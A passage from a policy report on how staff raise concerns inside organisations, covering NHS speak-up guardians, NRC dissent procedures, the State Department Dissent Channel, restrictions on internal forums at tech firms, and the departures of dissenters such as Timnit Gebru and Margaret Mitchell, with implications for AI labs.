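A court might also demand the ombudsperson's testimony. The ombudspersons' association expects its members to resist. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every US state to adopt a model law that would make conversations with an ombudsperson confidential.

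### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The largest experiment with such advisers began when Sir Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, reviewed how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. His recommendations led to the creation of the National Guardian's Office, according to the charity Protect, quoted in Ground News' *Healthwatch closure*.

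NHS organisations appoint their own guardians, and the standard contract for NHS services requires them to have one. A guardian listens to a worker in confidence, takes the concern to someone who can deal with it, and checks that the worker gets an answer. This is a more active role than an ombudsperson's. The national office trained guardians, gave new ones a mentor and published guidance on appointing them fairly, but most guardians work for the organisation whose managers they have to challenge.

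The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) records 184 support calls in the year to March 2026. Over a third came from speak-up guardians who wanted support in the role, often because their leaders gave them too little backing or time for the work.

The number of cases rose almost every year:

| Year, April to March | Cases brought to guardians |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 |
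| 2018/19 | 12,244 |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 |
| 2025/26, first half only | 18,113 |

The rise in cases doesn't show that staff became more willing to speak. The number of guardians grew faster than the number of cases, from about 200 in 2017 to 1,519 in March 2026, so the average caseload fell from roughly 35 cases a year per guardian to 25. Many of the newer guardians work in small organisations such as hospices, where one would expect fewer cases.

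Only 12% of the cases brought to speak-up guardians in the first half of 2025/26 were anonymous, compared with more than half of reports to commercial hotlines. People may be more willing to give their name to someone they can meet and judge for themselves first. In one case from an ambulance service, a staff member had told others parts of what happened in a sexual assault but gave the full account only to the guardian, whose independence they trusted.

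Patient safety or quality came up in 17% of cases, and colleagues' attitudes and behaviour in 42%. A guardian at an AI lab should likewise expect to hear more about overbearing managers than about flawed evaluations. Hearing about managers would still be useful for safety, because someone who is afraid of a manager is unlikely to tell that manager that a test is out of date.

Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback in that half-year, 74% said they would speak up again. Guardians had no feedback for the other 71% of cases, and people who felt let down may have been less likely to reply. In 2.6% of cases, a worker indicated that they had suffered for speaking up. That figure is a poor measure of how often guardians' clients face retaliation, since it could include people who went to the guardian because of earlier retaliation and miss anyone whose manager retaliated after the case closed.

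The annual NHS staff survey includes people who have never contacted a guardian. In 2025, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.5% and 47.6%. At least 15 in every 100 staff therefore felt safe reporting unsafe practice but weren't confident that their organisation would act. They resemble Ben, the imaginary researcher who kept quiet mainly because he thought a report would change nothing. A guardian who can offer only confidentiality and sympathy won't persuade many of them to speak up.

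The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to a five-year low of 6.37 out of 10 shortly after guardians' busiest year on record. This doesn't show that guardians are ineffective, since the health service was under heavy pressure and confidence might have fallen further without them. But the NHS required guardians everywhere, so there are no similar hospitals without them for comparison.

Local accounts are encouraging, though they come from the people who run the schemes. At the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust, which has more than 17,000 staff, the guardians recruited 16 "champions" from clinical, office and facilities teams to direct colleagues to the guardians. The guardians report that doctors began speaking up more often and that hospital porters raised problems nobody had known about. A lab could copy this cheaply by finding one trusted person in each research group. It might also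 need someone for contractors, since about 60% of temporary workers told the National Guardian's Office that they had no voice in the NHS.

### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025, Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended that others take over the work of the National Guardian's Office. The National Guardian, Jayne Chidgey-Clark, retired soon afterwards. In *Dr Jayne Chidgey-Clark retires from her role as National Guardian for the NHS* (National Guardian's Office, 2025), she wrote of her "great sadness" at the decision and said there was still much more to do. The office published its last annual report in May 2026, ahead of closing in June.

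The guardians themselves remain, and the contract requires them until at least March 2027. According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, from 1 July 2026 NHS England supports the guardians and provides their basic training, while trusts and other providers take on more responsibility for making the arrangements work. Oversight goes to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services.

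A petition, *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office*, argues that the office safeguarded guardians' independence. Concern about the closure is reasonable, because a guardian whose chief executive ignores her can no longer ring a body that existed only to help people speak up. She has to ring the organisation that runs the health service, which has many other reasons to stay on good terms with her chief executive.

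### Objections that managers must answer

A guardian can press for an answer but can't require one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its staff two procedures that do require an answer. An employee reviewing a draft document can refuse to approve it and, if discussion doesn't settle the matter, file a "non-concurrence", which requires a written response. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains that the document then shows the reviewer's name with the objection beside it. If the agency has already taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion.

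The rules that the NRC (2023) issued for differing professional opinions work as follows:

1. The employee raises the disagreement with a supervisor, which should settle most cases.
2. If it doesn't, the employee submits a form, and officials set up a panel of staff who know the subject. They involve the employee in choosing the panel.
3. The panel sends its conclusions to a senior manager, who must give the employee a decision with reasons and set dates for any follow-up work.
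4. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official or, if the office concerned reports directly to the commissioners who head the agency, to them.

An employee can have a manager or the programme's administrator act as a surrogate. Contractors can use the procedure too, and the NRC can pay for the time they spend writing up their objection. Filing doesn't affect anyone's right to go to the inspector general or Congress.

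NRC staff rarely file differing professional opinions. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, but the NRC (2014) counted only 28 of these opinions in about ten years. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* lists 19 from 2014 to 2017, with some overlap in 2014, along with 63 non-concurrences.

The 2014 assessment reports that managers had ruled on 24 of the 28 opinions, but not how many of those rulings changed the agency's position. It also reports what nine people who had filed opinions thought of the process. All nine said that managers had heard their views, seven said the process added value to the final decision, and six had received an award for it.

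These answers may make the procedure look better than it was, because the NRC surveyed only the 12 people who had filed an opinion and still worked there. This excluded anyone who had left in disgust or under pressure.

People who had used the non-concurrence procedure were much less happy. In a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views. The NRC's inspector general had looked into such complaints in 2010. Auditors confirmed that several people's ratings fell in the period right after they objected, but couldn't establish that objecting was the cause.

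Fear of the procedures extended well beyond the people who used them. The NRC's study of reprisal, released with another *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that in 2015 about a third of staff thought using the procedures would harm a career, and about half didn't know whether it would. Yet the share who felt it was safe to speak up at the agency had risen from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. Staff can apparently come to feel safer speaking up while the formal dissent procedure keeps its bad reputation, perhaps because people use it only after relations have soured.

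David Lochbaum, a long-standing critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reads the study more harshly in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). He objects that the NRC has made nuclear plants fix their culture when smaller groups of workers were afraid to speak. He obtained an uncensored page showing that 100% of the people who answered a 2016 survey about differing professional opinions reported a negative consequence, though he concedes that this could be one person.

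The other weakness was speed. The NRC aimed to decide a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, or about six months, and sometimes missed that target. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes staff who formally opposed letting a reactor at the Palo Verde plant run for up to 62 days with one of its two emergency generators out of service. A review that took 135 business days would have ended about four months after the permission ran out.

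In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who review an objection now work only on that objection until they finish, and a screening tool sets the level of effort for each one based on its importance for safety. Two trials with non-concurrences took 7.5 business days on average, compared with 59 in the past. The faster timetable is an improvement for anyone objecting to an imminent decision. The screening is riskier, because the employee and the manager often disagree about how important the issue is.

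A version of the non-concurrence process would suit Ana better than a differing professional opinion, because it applies before the decision. If the launch documents needed her approval, she could withhold it on Tuesday, and whoever approved the release would have to answer her in writing within two days or postpone the launch.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department gave its diplomats a similar right in 1971, when many of them opposed the Vietnam War. Dissent Channel messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual forbids reprisals and calls for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. No panel of experts examines the objection, so diplomats have to persuade the leaders whose policy they oppose.

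Diplomats can sign a message together. In 2016, 51 of them called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and in January 2017 about 1,000 opposed President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Both messages reached the press, but neither persuaded the administration that received it. The White House spokesman said that diplomats who objected to the travel ban should get with the programme or go. In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and it did the following month.

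These messages are famous because they leaked or turned out to be right, so they are a poor guide to how often the channel works. The department doesn't routinely publish messages or replies, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Joint signatures probably protect each signer, since no department can easily punish 1,000 people. But each additional signer might leak the message, and a leak lets leaders talk about disloyalty instead of the policy.

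### Advisers for people at AI labs

The recipients that OpenAI lists for misconduct reports all act for the company, so none of them is an ombudsperson. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is not one either, because the officer takes part in release decisions. Another developer may have an ombudsperson but mention the role only to staff.

The 2024 Right to Warn letter, as quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, asked for more than an internal adviser. It called for an anonymous process through which current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization". Such an organisation could employ people who understand dangerous-capability tests, which a lab's ombudsperson probably wouldn't understand. But companies would have to agree to let it see the confidential material it needed to judge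 a test result.

A more modest idea is to let insiders ask outside experts questions that contain no secrets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service finds independent experts for people who want to check a concern anonymously. Without naming her company or revealing its results, Ana could ask whether five weeks of further training has ever raised a model's score on a biological-risk test by more than a few points. She can worry a little less if the expert says this hardly ever happens, or tell her manager if the expert knows of several examples.

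But the expert's answer is limited by what Ana can disclose. She can't tell the expert how close the old score was to the danger threshold, and even a general question might identify her employer if only one lab is about to launch a model. Ana might well want to talk to both an internal ombudsperson, who can hear the details, and an outside expert, who can understand them.

### Can an employee of the company be independent of it?

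One objection to an ombudsperson is that the company pays their salary. Executives who dislike what they hear can cut the ombudsperson's budget, leave them out of meetings or replace them with someone more agreeable. Staff know this, and they won't take concerns to an ombudsperson they don't trust.

Direct access to the board is the most useful safeguard, because it gives the ombudsperson someone to turn to when the problem is the chief executive. The ombuds profession's standards may soon become weaker on this point. They currently call for reporting to the highest authority possible, but the wording proposed in January 2026 refers to the highest level of "senior leadership" needed to ensure independence. Under that wording, a company could argue that the chief executive is high enough. The International Ombuds Association (2026) invited final comments on its revised draft by July, according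 to its blog.

The standards don't require a fixed term. A fixed term would make it harder to remove an ombudsperson over an awkward case, but someone hoping for a second term, or for a better job at the company afterwards, would still have a reason to please executives. A single term of five or six years, with a ban on other jobs at the company, would weaken that incentive, but fewer people would be willing to take the post.

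Hiring an outside ombuds firm secures less independence than it seems to, because the lab can decline to renew the contract. Several labs could instead pay into a common fund that employs one ombuds office for all of them, so that no single lab could get rid of it. Each lab would then have to trust its secrets to an office that also serves its rivals.

Public reports would let staff and outsiders see whether the office is busy and whether executives act on its warnings. The National Guardian's Office published figures that embarrassed the health service, including the number of staff who expected nothing to happen if they raised a concern. A lab's ombudsperson would have far fewer cases and, as with staff surveys, would have to avoid publishing results for small teams that could identify individuals.

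None of these measures protects the office from being closed. Ministers closed the National Guardian's office on the advice of a review, even though she worked outside the hospitals she oversaw, had her own staff and reported to Parliament each year. A lab's executives could close an ombudsperson's office with less publicity. The company could make that harder by requiring in the ombudsperson's charter that only the full board can abolish the post, and that the board must publish its reasons first.

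## Open discussion forums at tech companies and their restriction

Employees can raise a concern privately with an ombudsperson, but if they post it in an internal forum, thousands of colleagues may see it and who wrote it. Technology companies have long run such forums, including mailing lists, message boards, channels on the workplace chat program Slack, and staff meetings where anyone can question executives. Since 2019 several companies have restricted what staff may discuss in them.

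If Ana, who found the outdated bioweapons test, filed a report, only compliance staff and perhaps a few experts would read it. If she posted in a company-wide channel instead, colleagues could add evidence, for example that another team made the same mistake last spring. Executives could ignore her, but everyone would see them do it. If they ordered a new test, people like Ben, who expects complaints to change nothing, would see that too.

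### Google's forums and Project Maven

Google has the longest public record of open debate. From 1999 its founders held a weekly all-hands meeting called TGIF, where employees questioned them directly. Staff later submitted questions online and voted on which ones executives should answer. They also argued on internal mailing lists. In 2010 two engineers built Memegen, a message board for captioned pictures that often mocked the company's failures, according to HR Grapevine's *Google to limit employee messaging forum features after arguments about war* (2024). HRKatha reported that employees used Memegen to react live during all-hands meetings.

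These forums had their greatest effect in 2018. Google had agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Employees who learned of the contract objected on internal lists, and critics debated it with executives in sessions that Google broadcast to its offices. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned.

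Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept then published leaked internal emails in which colleagues expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. In an open forum, leaders have to commit to an answer that people with other information can check, but in this case the correction came from the leak.

In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired the next year. A week later Pichai published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. The employee protest changed what Google did for several years, but it didn't stop the project, and the leadership remained free to abandon the pledge.

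### From the 2019 guidelines to 2026

Google staff went on to protest against a censored search engine for China and the company's handling of sexual harassment. In August 2019 Google issued new community guidelines that discouraged "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" (Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). Google attributed the guidelines to a year of "increased incivility" on its internal platforms, according to HR Dive. *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (Bloomberg Law, 2019) reported that the company also planned a tool for flagging posts and a team of moderators for its message boards.

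The memo was aimed at "debates about non-work topics", as quoted by JD Supra, and whether a team tested the right model is plainly a work topic. But many questions about AI, like Maven, involve both a product and a political controversy. In the guidelines, Google also told staff not to assume they had the full story and to avoid controversies "disruptive to the workplace", according to Engadget (2019). Someone in Ana's position would post precisely because she never has the full story. Google also warned against false or misleading statements about its products, so if Ana turned out to be wrong about the test, an unfriendly manager could say she had made one.

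In November 2019 Google CEO Sundar Pichai cut the weekly all-hands meeting to once a month and narrowed it to products and business strategy. He complained of a coordinated effort to leak the discussion after every meeting. He told staff that only about a quarter of them watched in a given week, compared with 80% a decade earlier. This decline suggests the meeting had already lost much of its value as a place to confront leaders.

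In a September 2019 settlement with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise at work, Google agreed to remind staff that they could discuss their working conditions. Two months later it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, saying that they had broken data-security rules. In December it dismissed Kathryn Spiers, an engineer who had written a browser pop-up telling colleagues about their labour rights. A year later the Board's lawyers issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully dismissing Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland. The complaint opened a case but did not establish that Google had broken the law. Google maintained that both had misused their access to its systems.

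Researchers could also face risks for posting to internal email lists. When Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020, the company cited an email she had sent to an internal group.

In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. Pichai told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The same month, after angry arguments about the war in Gaza on the internal message board Memegen, Google announced that it would remove the board's thumbs-down button and popularity counts. HRKatha reported that Google considered coordinated downvoting a "bullying tactic". That's a fair complaint, since a few dozen people could bury an unpopular post. But the counts also showed employees how widely colleagues shared a view, and some feared losing what WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message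 Board After Employees Feud Over War* called a "real-time gauge of worker sentiment".

Langley reports in *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes* that Google had barred political posts on Memegen by that November's US election, so employees made memes about the ban instead. Employees also continued to criticize products. In May 2026, as Google presented its new AI products at its annual conference, an employee posted a meme, obtained by 404 Media, promising "entirely new ways to slop". Google had evidently not silenced its staff, but mocking an AI coding tool is much safer than accusing a named team of faulty safety tests.

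### Coinbase, Basecamp, Meta and Microsoft

In September 2020, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked employees not to debate political causes unrelated to their work. He argued that such debates distracted people and divided the company, citing trouble at Google and Facebook. He offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed, and about 5% of the staff took it.

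In April 2021, the founders of Basecamp, a small software company, went further and banned political discussion on the company's internal platform, which they considered a distraction that drained people's energy. About a third of the staff left. The dispute had started over an internal list of customers' names that employees found funny and had kept for years. The founders' announcement also called for no more "dwelling on past decisions". At an AI lab, that rule would do more damage than a ban on politics, because people often learn that a safety decision was wrong only after they have made it.

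Meta told staff in 2022 not to discuss abortion on its internal network, saying that even respectful posts could leave colleagues feeling targeted. Later that year it extended the ban to other divisive subjects, including gun rights and vaccines. Before an all-hands meeting in January 2025, it warned that executives would skip questions whose answers might be "unproductive" if they leaked, which would probably include a question about a failed safety test. Staff can still get a response on other matters. In June, Fortune (2026) described an internal email in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the company's communication about reorganising its AI division "atrocious" after members of a 6,500-person team had complained.

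In 2025 Microsoft dismissed employees who had interrupted company events or occupied its president's office to protest the Israeli military's use of its cloud services. In May staff found that emails containing words such as "Gaza" or "genocide" were not getting through. Microsoft said it was reducing mass political emails to people who hadn't opted in, and that it had a separate forum for those who had. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. It credited an investigation by the Guardian, not the protesters, though current and former employees had been raising the issue for more than a year. Microsoft then added an option to its reporting portal for raising concerns, anonymously if desired, about how customers use its technology. This moved objections from open discussion to individual reports, where employees can't see how many colleagues share them.

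### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. A company cannot legally punish staff for comparing salaries, complaining about hours or criticising a manager's treatment of them. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a research lead who assigns and disciplines staff may have no protection.

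The National Labor Relations Act usually doesn't protect employees who object to a product rather than to their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted for the residents' sake and not to improve their own conditions.

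This is awkward for people at AI labs, who mostly worry about what a model might do to the public. If Ana posts that the bioweapons result is out of date, she is probably in the same position as the nursing-home staff. She would have a better claim if she and two colleagues wrote about their working conditions, such as a launch schedule that forced them to work through the night and skip checks, or managers who punished people for raising concerns. The law therefore gives employees a reason to describe a danger to the public as a problem with their own jobs.

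Employees don't gain a right to use company equipment just because their speech is protected. In December 2019 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers could generally bar staff from using work email for organising if staff had other reasonable ways to communicate. California's whistleblower statutes may cover some safety concerns that labour law doesn't, though a post in a company-wide channel may not count as a protected report.

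### Debate inside the AI labs

OpenAI conducts nearly all its business on Slack. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in mid-2025, recalled in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he received about ten emails while there. Senior executives, including Altman, regularly joined discussions on Slack. He thought the best ideas tended to win and that the team planning to do the work typically made the decision. An argument in a channel could therefore change something the same day, but it could also fail to reach anyone responsible for the whole product. French-Owen left on good terms and worked on a coding tool, so his account covers technical debate better than dissent about safety.

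OpenAI's leaders also take questions at staff meetings, where employees can get a same-day answer about a decision that few reporting lines could provide. Hours after the board fired Altman in November 2023, employees asked Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, whether it had been a coup. He disagreed with the word but conceded that the way the board did it was "not ideal", The Information reported.

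Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, described open disagreement at the company as normal until then. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to share their letter widely inside the company. OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking out, according to NPR. Both sides have an interest in how outsiders see the dismissals, but the researchers had little reason to exaggerate how open the company used to be.

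Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, in an office of about forty people. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) recalls leaders as very responsive to criticism. When the company brought in a sushi chef, a co-founder complained on Slack the next day that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Vendrov doubted that the company's alignment research would work on more powerful models, but he soon "swallowed" those doubts. Nobody had threatened him, but his colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win the arguments, so he decided that he needed better ones. Open debate rewards people who can defend a position on the spot, and a junior employee with a vague but correct worry may lose to a fluent colleague who is wrong. Vendrov wrote from memory, more than three years later, about a few emotionally intense months.

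Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks to the whole company for about an hour every two weeks, working from a document of three or four pages. He also answers employees' questions there and in his own Slack channel, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*. Amodei said he wanted a reputation for "telling the company the truth about what's happening". Frank talk from the top probably makes it easier to ask a hard question. But these talks are more a briefing than a debate, and employees hear his opinions before they offer their own. Anthropic also has a staff forum for safety concerns, but it doesn't appear to have explained publicly who reads the posts or whether anyone has to reply.

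Less is known about Google DeepMind, whose employees can also use Google's forums. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter asking DeepMind to end its involvement with military organisations. At a staff meeting the next month, an executive answered that DeepMind would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance, TIME reported. Signers complained that they had received no meaningful response.

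### Who can enter the channel

Secrecy inside AI labs predates the current race, and some of it came from people worried about safety. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by The Information, reports that Amodei made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private at OpenAI because he thought some findings were dangerous to spread. The company was still encouraging staff to share research at the time. He also wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

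OpenAI has since divided its staff much further. French-Owen described several Slack workspaces with different permissions. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept sensitive projects inside "tents". While it was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office spaces. Vendrov now calls Anthropic a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets". By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees and had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture, according to former employees and others who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

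For Ana, this could mean that only twelve people can read the channel where she may discuss the test. They know the subject better than most of the company, so she might still get a correct answer, but most of them want to launch on Thursday, and some ran the test. The people most useful to her are outsiders with no stake in the date, such as an evaluator from another project, and they can't see the thread. If she describes the problem in a wider channel to reach them, she may break the rules on confidential information, which would give the company a legitimate reason to discipline her.

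### How large should a forum be?

Companies have good reasons for some limits. Leaders speak less frankly if they expect to read their answers in the press. In July 2025 Wired published a Slack message in which Amodei explained to staff, with some discomfort, why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. A forum can also become a place to harass colleagues, and long arguments about elections take time from work. AI labs also worry about espionage. Vendrov recalled an FBI agent telling an Anthropic staff meeting that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. A detailed post about how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

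A post with more readers is more likely to get a useful answer, but also more likely to leak. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each reader independently has a 1% chance of knowing something that would settle Ana's question and a 1-in-20,000 chance of leaking her post.

| People who can read the post | Chance that at least one can settle the question | Chance that at least one leaks it |
|---|---|---|
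| 5 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 4,000 | Almost 100% | 18% |

Expanding a forum from 40 readers to 300 makes an answer nearly three times as likely. Expanding it further to 4,000 adds almost nothing to that chance but makes a leak about twelve times as likely. A lab could therefore open a safety channel to a few hundred evaluators, engineers and security staff from different projects and get most of the benefit.

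But a larger audience also puts more pressure on leaders, since an executive can disappoint 300 specialists more easily than the whole company. Critics who lose their forum may also start private group chats or talk to journalists, so a restriction meant to prevent leaks could cause some. A lab could avoid part of this by limiting dangerous details but letting staff discuss in the wider forum whether a test took place, who approved it and why.

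### Whether debate changed decisions

Maven is the clearest success, but open debate was only part of the campaign. Employees also signed a petition, resigned and drew press coverage, so it's impossible to say what the debate would have achieved alone. Google's censored search engine for China is a similar case. About 1,400 employees signed a letter about it in 2018, and the company confirmed the next year that it had ended the project, but members of Congress had also objected.

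The share of staff who object doesn't explain much about how a company responds. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about 5% of Google's workforce, roughly the same share as at Google DeepMind in 2024, where the signers got little more than an answer at a staff meeting. One likely difference is that Google in 2018 was afraid of losing engineers it couldn't easily replace. Many technology workers have since become more afraid of losing their jobs. Fortune reported that the head of Blind, an anonymous forum for employees of different companies, described a shift to "mass anxiety". Leading AI researchers still have plenty of offers, so they may be among the few whose objections still make employers worry that they will leave.

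A closed group can also have influence. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months, according to 凤凰网. Amodei was a senior leader whom the company badly wanted to keep, which may have mattered more than how many people heard the argument.

All these disputes concerned contracts, investments or whole products. In Ana's case, by contrast, one person notices a technical mistake two days before a launch. Open channels may work best for such mistakes, since the right engineer can settle them with a reply within minutes, but outsiders seldom hear about these cases.

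According to Mills, the biggest debate now inside OpenAI and Anthropic is whether to stop releasing their most powerful models, or even stop training new ones. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Anthropic replied that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. It didn't say whether employees' objections contributed to the delay.

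## Dissenters who left or were dismissed, 2020 to early 2026

Several of the best-known people who objected to something inside an AI company later resigned or lost their jobs. Most had raised their objections through ordinary routes, such as a manager, a mailing list or a private talk with a director. They and the company often disagree about why they left. These cases are a poor guide to how labs usually treat critics, but they have produced emails, memos and sworn testimony, which can't be obtained from surveys.

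### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

For about two years, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, a dozen or so researchers who studied how AI could harm people. Microsoft and Amazon sold face-recognition services that customers could use for almost anything, including police work. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the team helped Google launch a service that recognised only public figures, which Google offered only to media companies it had vetted. This is one of the few documented cases of internal critics narrowing an AI product before launch, and the restrictions may have cost Google revenue.

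In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a copy from one of them. The paper discussed the energy used in training and the difficulty of checking huge text collections for bias, and it relied on earlier studies rather than new experiments. Gebru had told Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, and the communications department that she was drafting it.

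In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it, and gave her about a week. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not to pass it on. Gebru replied with six pages of questions and explanations. According to Google, one reason managers were not more open was that they feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

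Gebru then sent two emails on the same day. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave once her team could cope without her. She sent the other to an internal list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. Platformer printed it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it, Gebru accused Google of silencing marginalised people and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "there is zero accountability".

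Kacholia turned down the deal the next day and told Gebru that her employment would end sooner than Gebru had proposed. Kacholia said parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google maintains that Gebru resigned, but she says it fired her. She later clarified that nobody had explicitly told her so, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* (2021). Dean wrote to staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Colleagues replied in an open letter that Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it, according to VentureBeat (2020). They also looked at how Google had treated other papers and found that 41% of internal reviews took place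 after the deadline, Vice reported.

That figure makes lateness a weak reason to single out this paper, but Google never gave lateness as the reason Gebru left. It said she had set conditions it couldn't accept, and it ended her employment immediately because of her email to colleagues. The email was a complaint about what happens to people who complain, so whether Google retaliated depends on whether one sees the email as dissent or as misconduct by a manager.

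Google reviewed Gebru's departure, and in February 2021 Dean told staff that the company should have handled it "with more sensitivity". He announced that HR staff would review sensitive departures and that Google would clarify its rules for publishing sensitive research. Gebru complained that the company was adopting some of what she had asked for without holding anyone accountable. Four months later, Simonite still couldn't establish who had decided to stop the paper or why.

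Other researchers feared that managers would police their work more closely. Nicholas Carlini complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models to play down the problems it described.

### Margaret Mitchell's search for evidence

In 2019 Mitchell and Gebru joined two others in circulating an internal document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. After Gebru left, Mitchell criticised the company on Twitter and in a long memo. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell also used automated software to search her work emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

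Google's security system detected the activity, and the company suspended Mitchell's access in January 2021. It dismissed her on 19 February, hours after Dean announced the results of the Gebru review. Google accused her of several violations, including removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reports that, according to Google, investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline. Mitchell said most of the allegations were news to her. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Her union had expressed concern about retaliation when Google suspended her.

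Nobody seems to dispute that Mitchell ran the software, but accounts differ on what it collected. Simonite's sources inside Google described it as a script for retrieving her own notes about discriminatory incidents, which sounds much milder than Google's description. Outsiders can't judge without a list of the files, which Google has not published.

Mitchell's case illustrates a risk for employees who suspect retaliation. They need records to prove it, but the company owns nearly all of those records, and copying them can break its rules. The company could then dismiss the employees for how they gathered evidence.

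### The complaints to OpenAI's board in 2023

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, confided his concerns about Sam Altman to Helen Toner, another director. Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that this was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on one incident.

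Sutskever also talked to the other two independent directors, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent all three independent directors a 52-page memo. In testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that the memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear".

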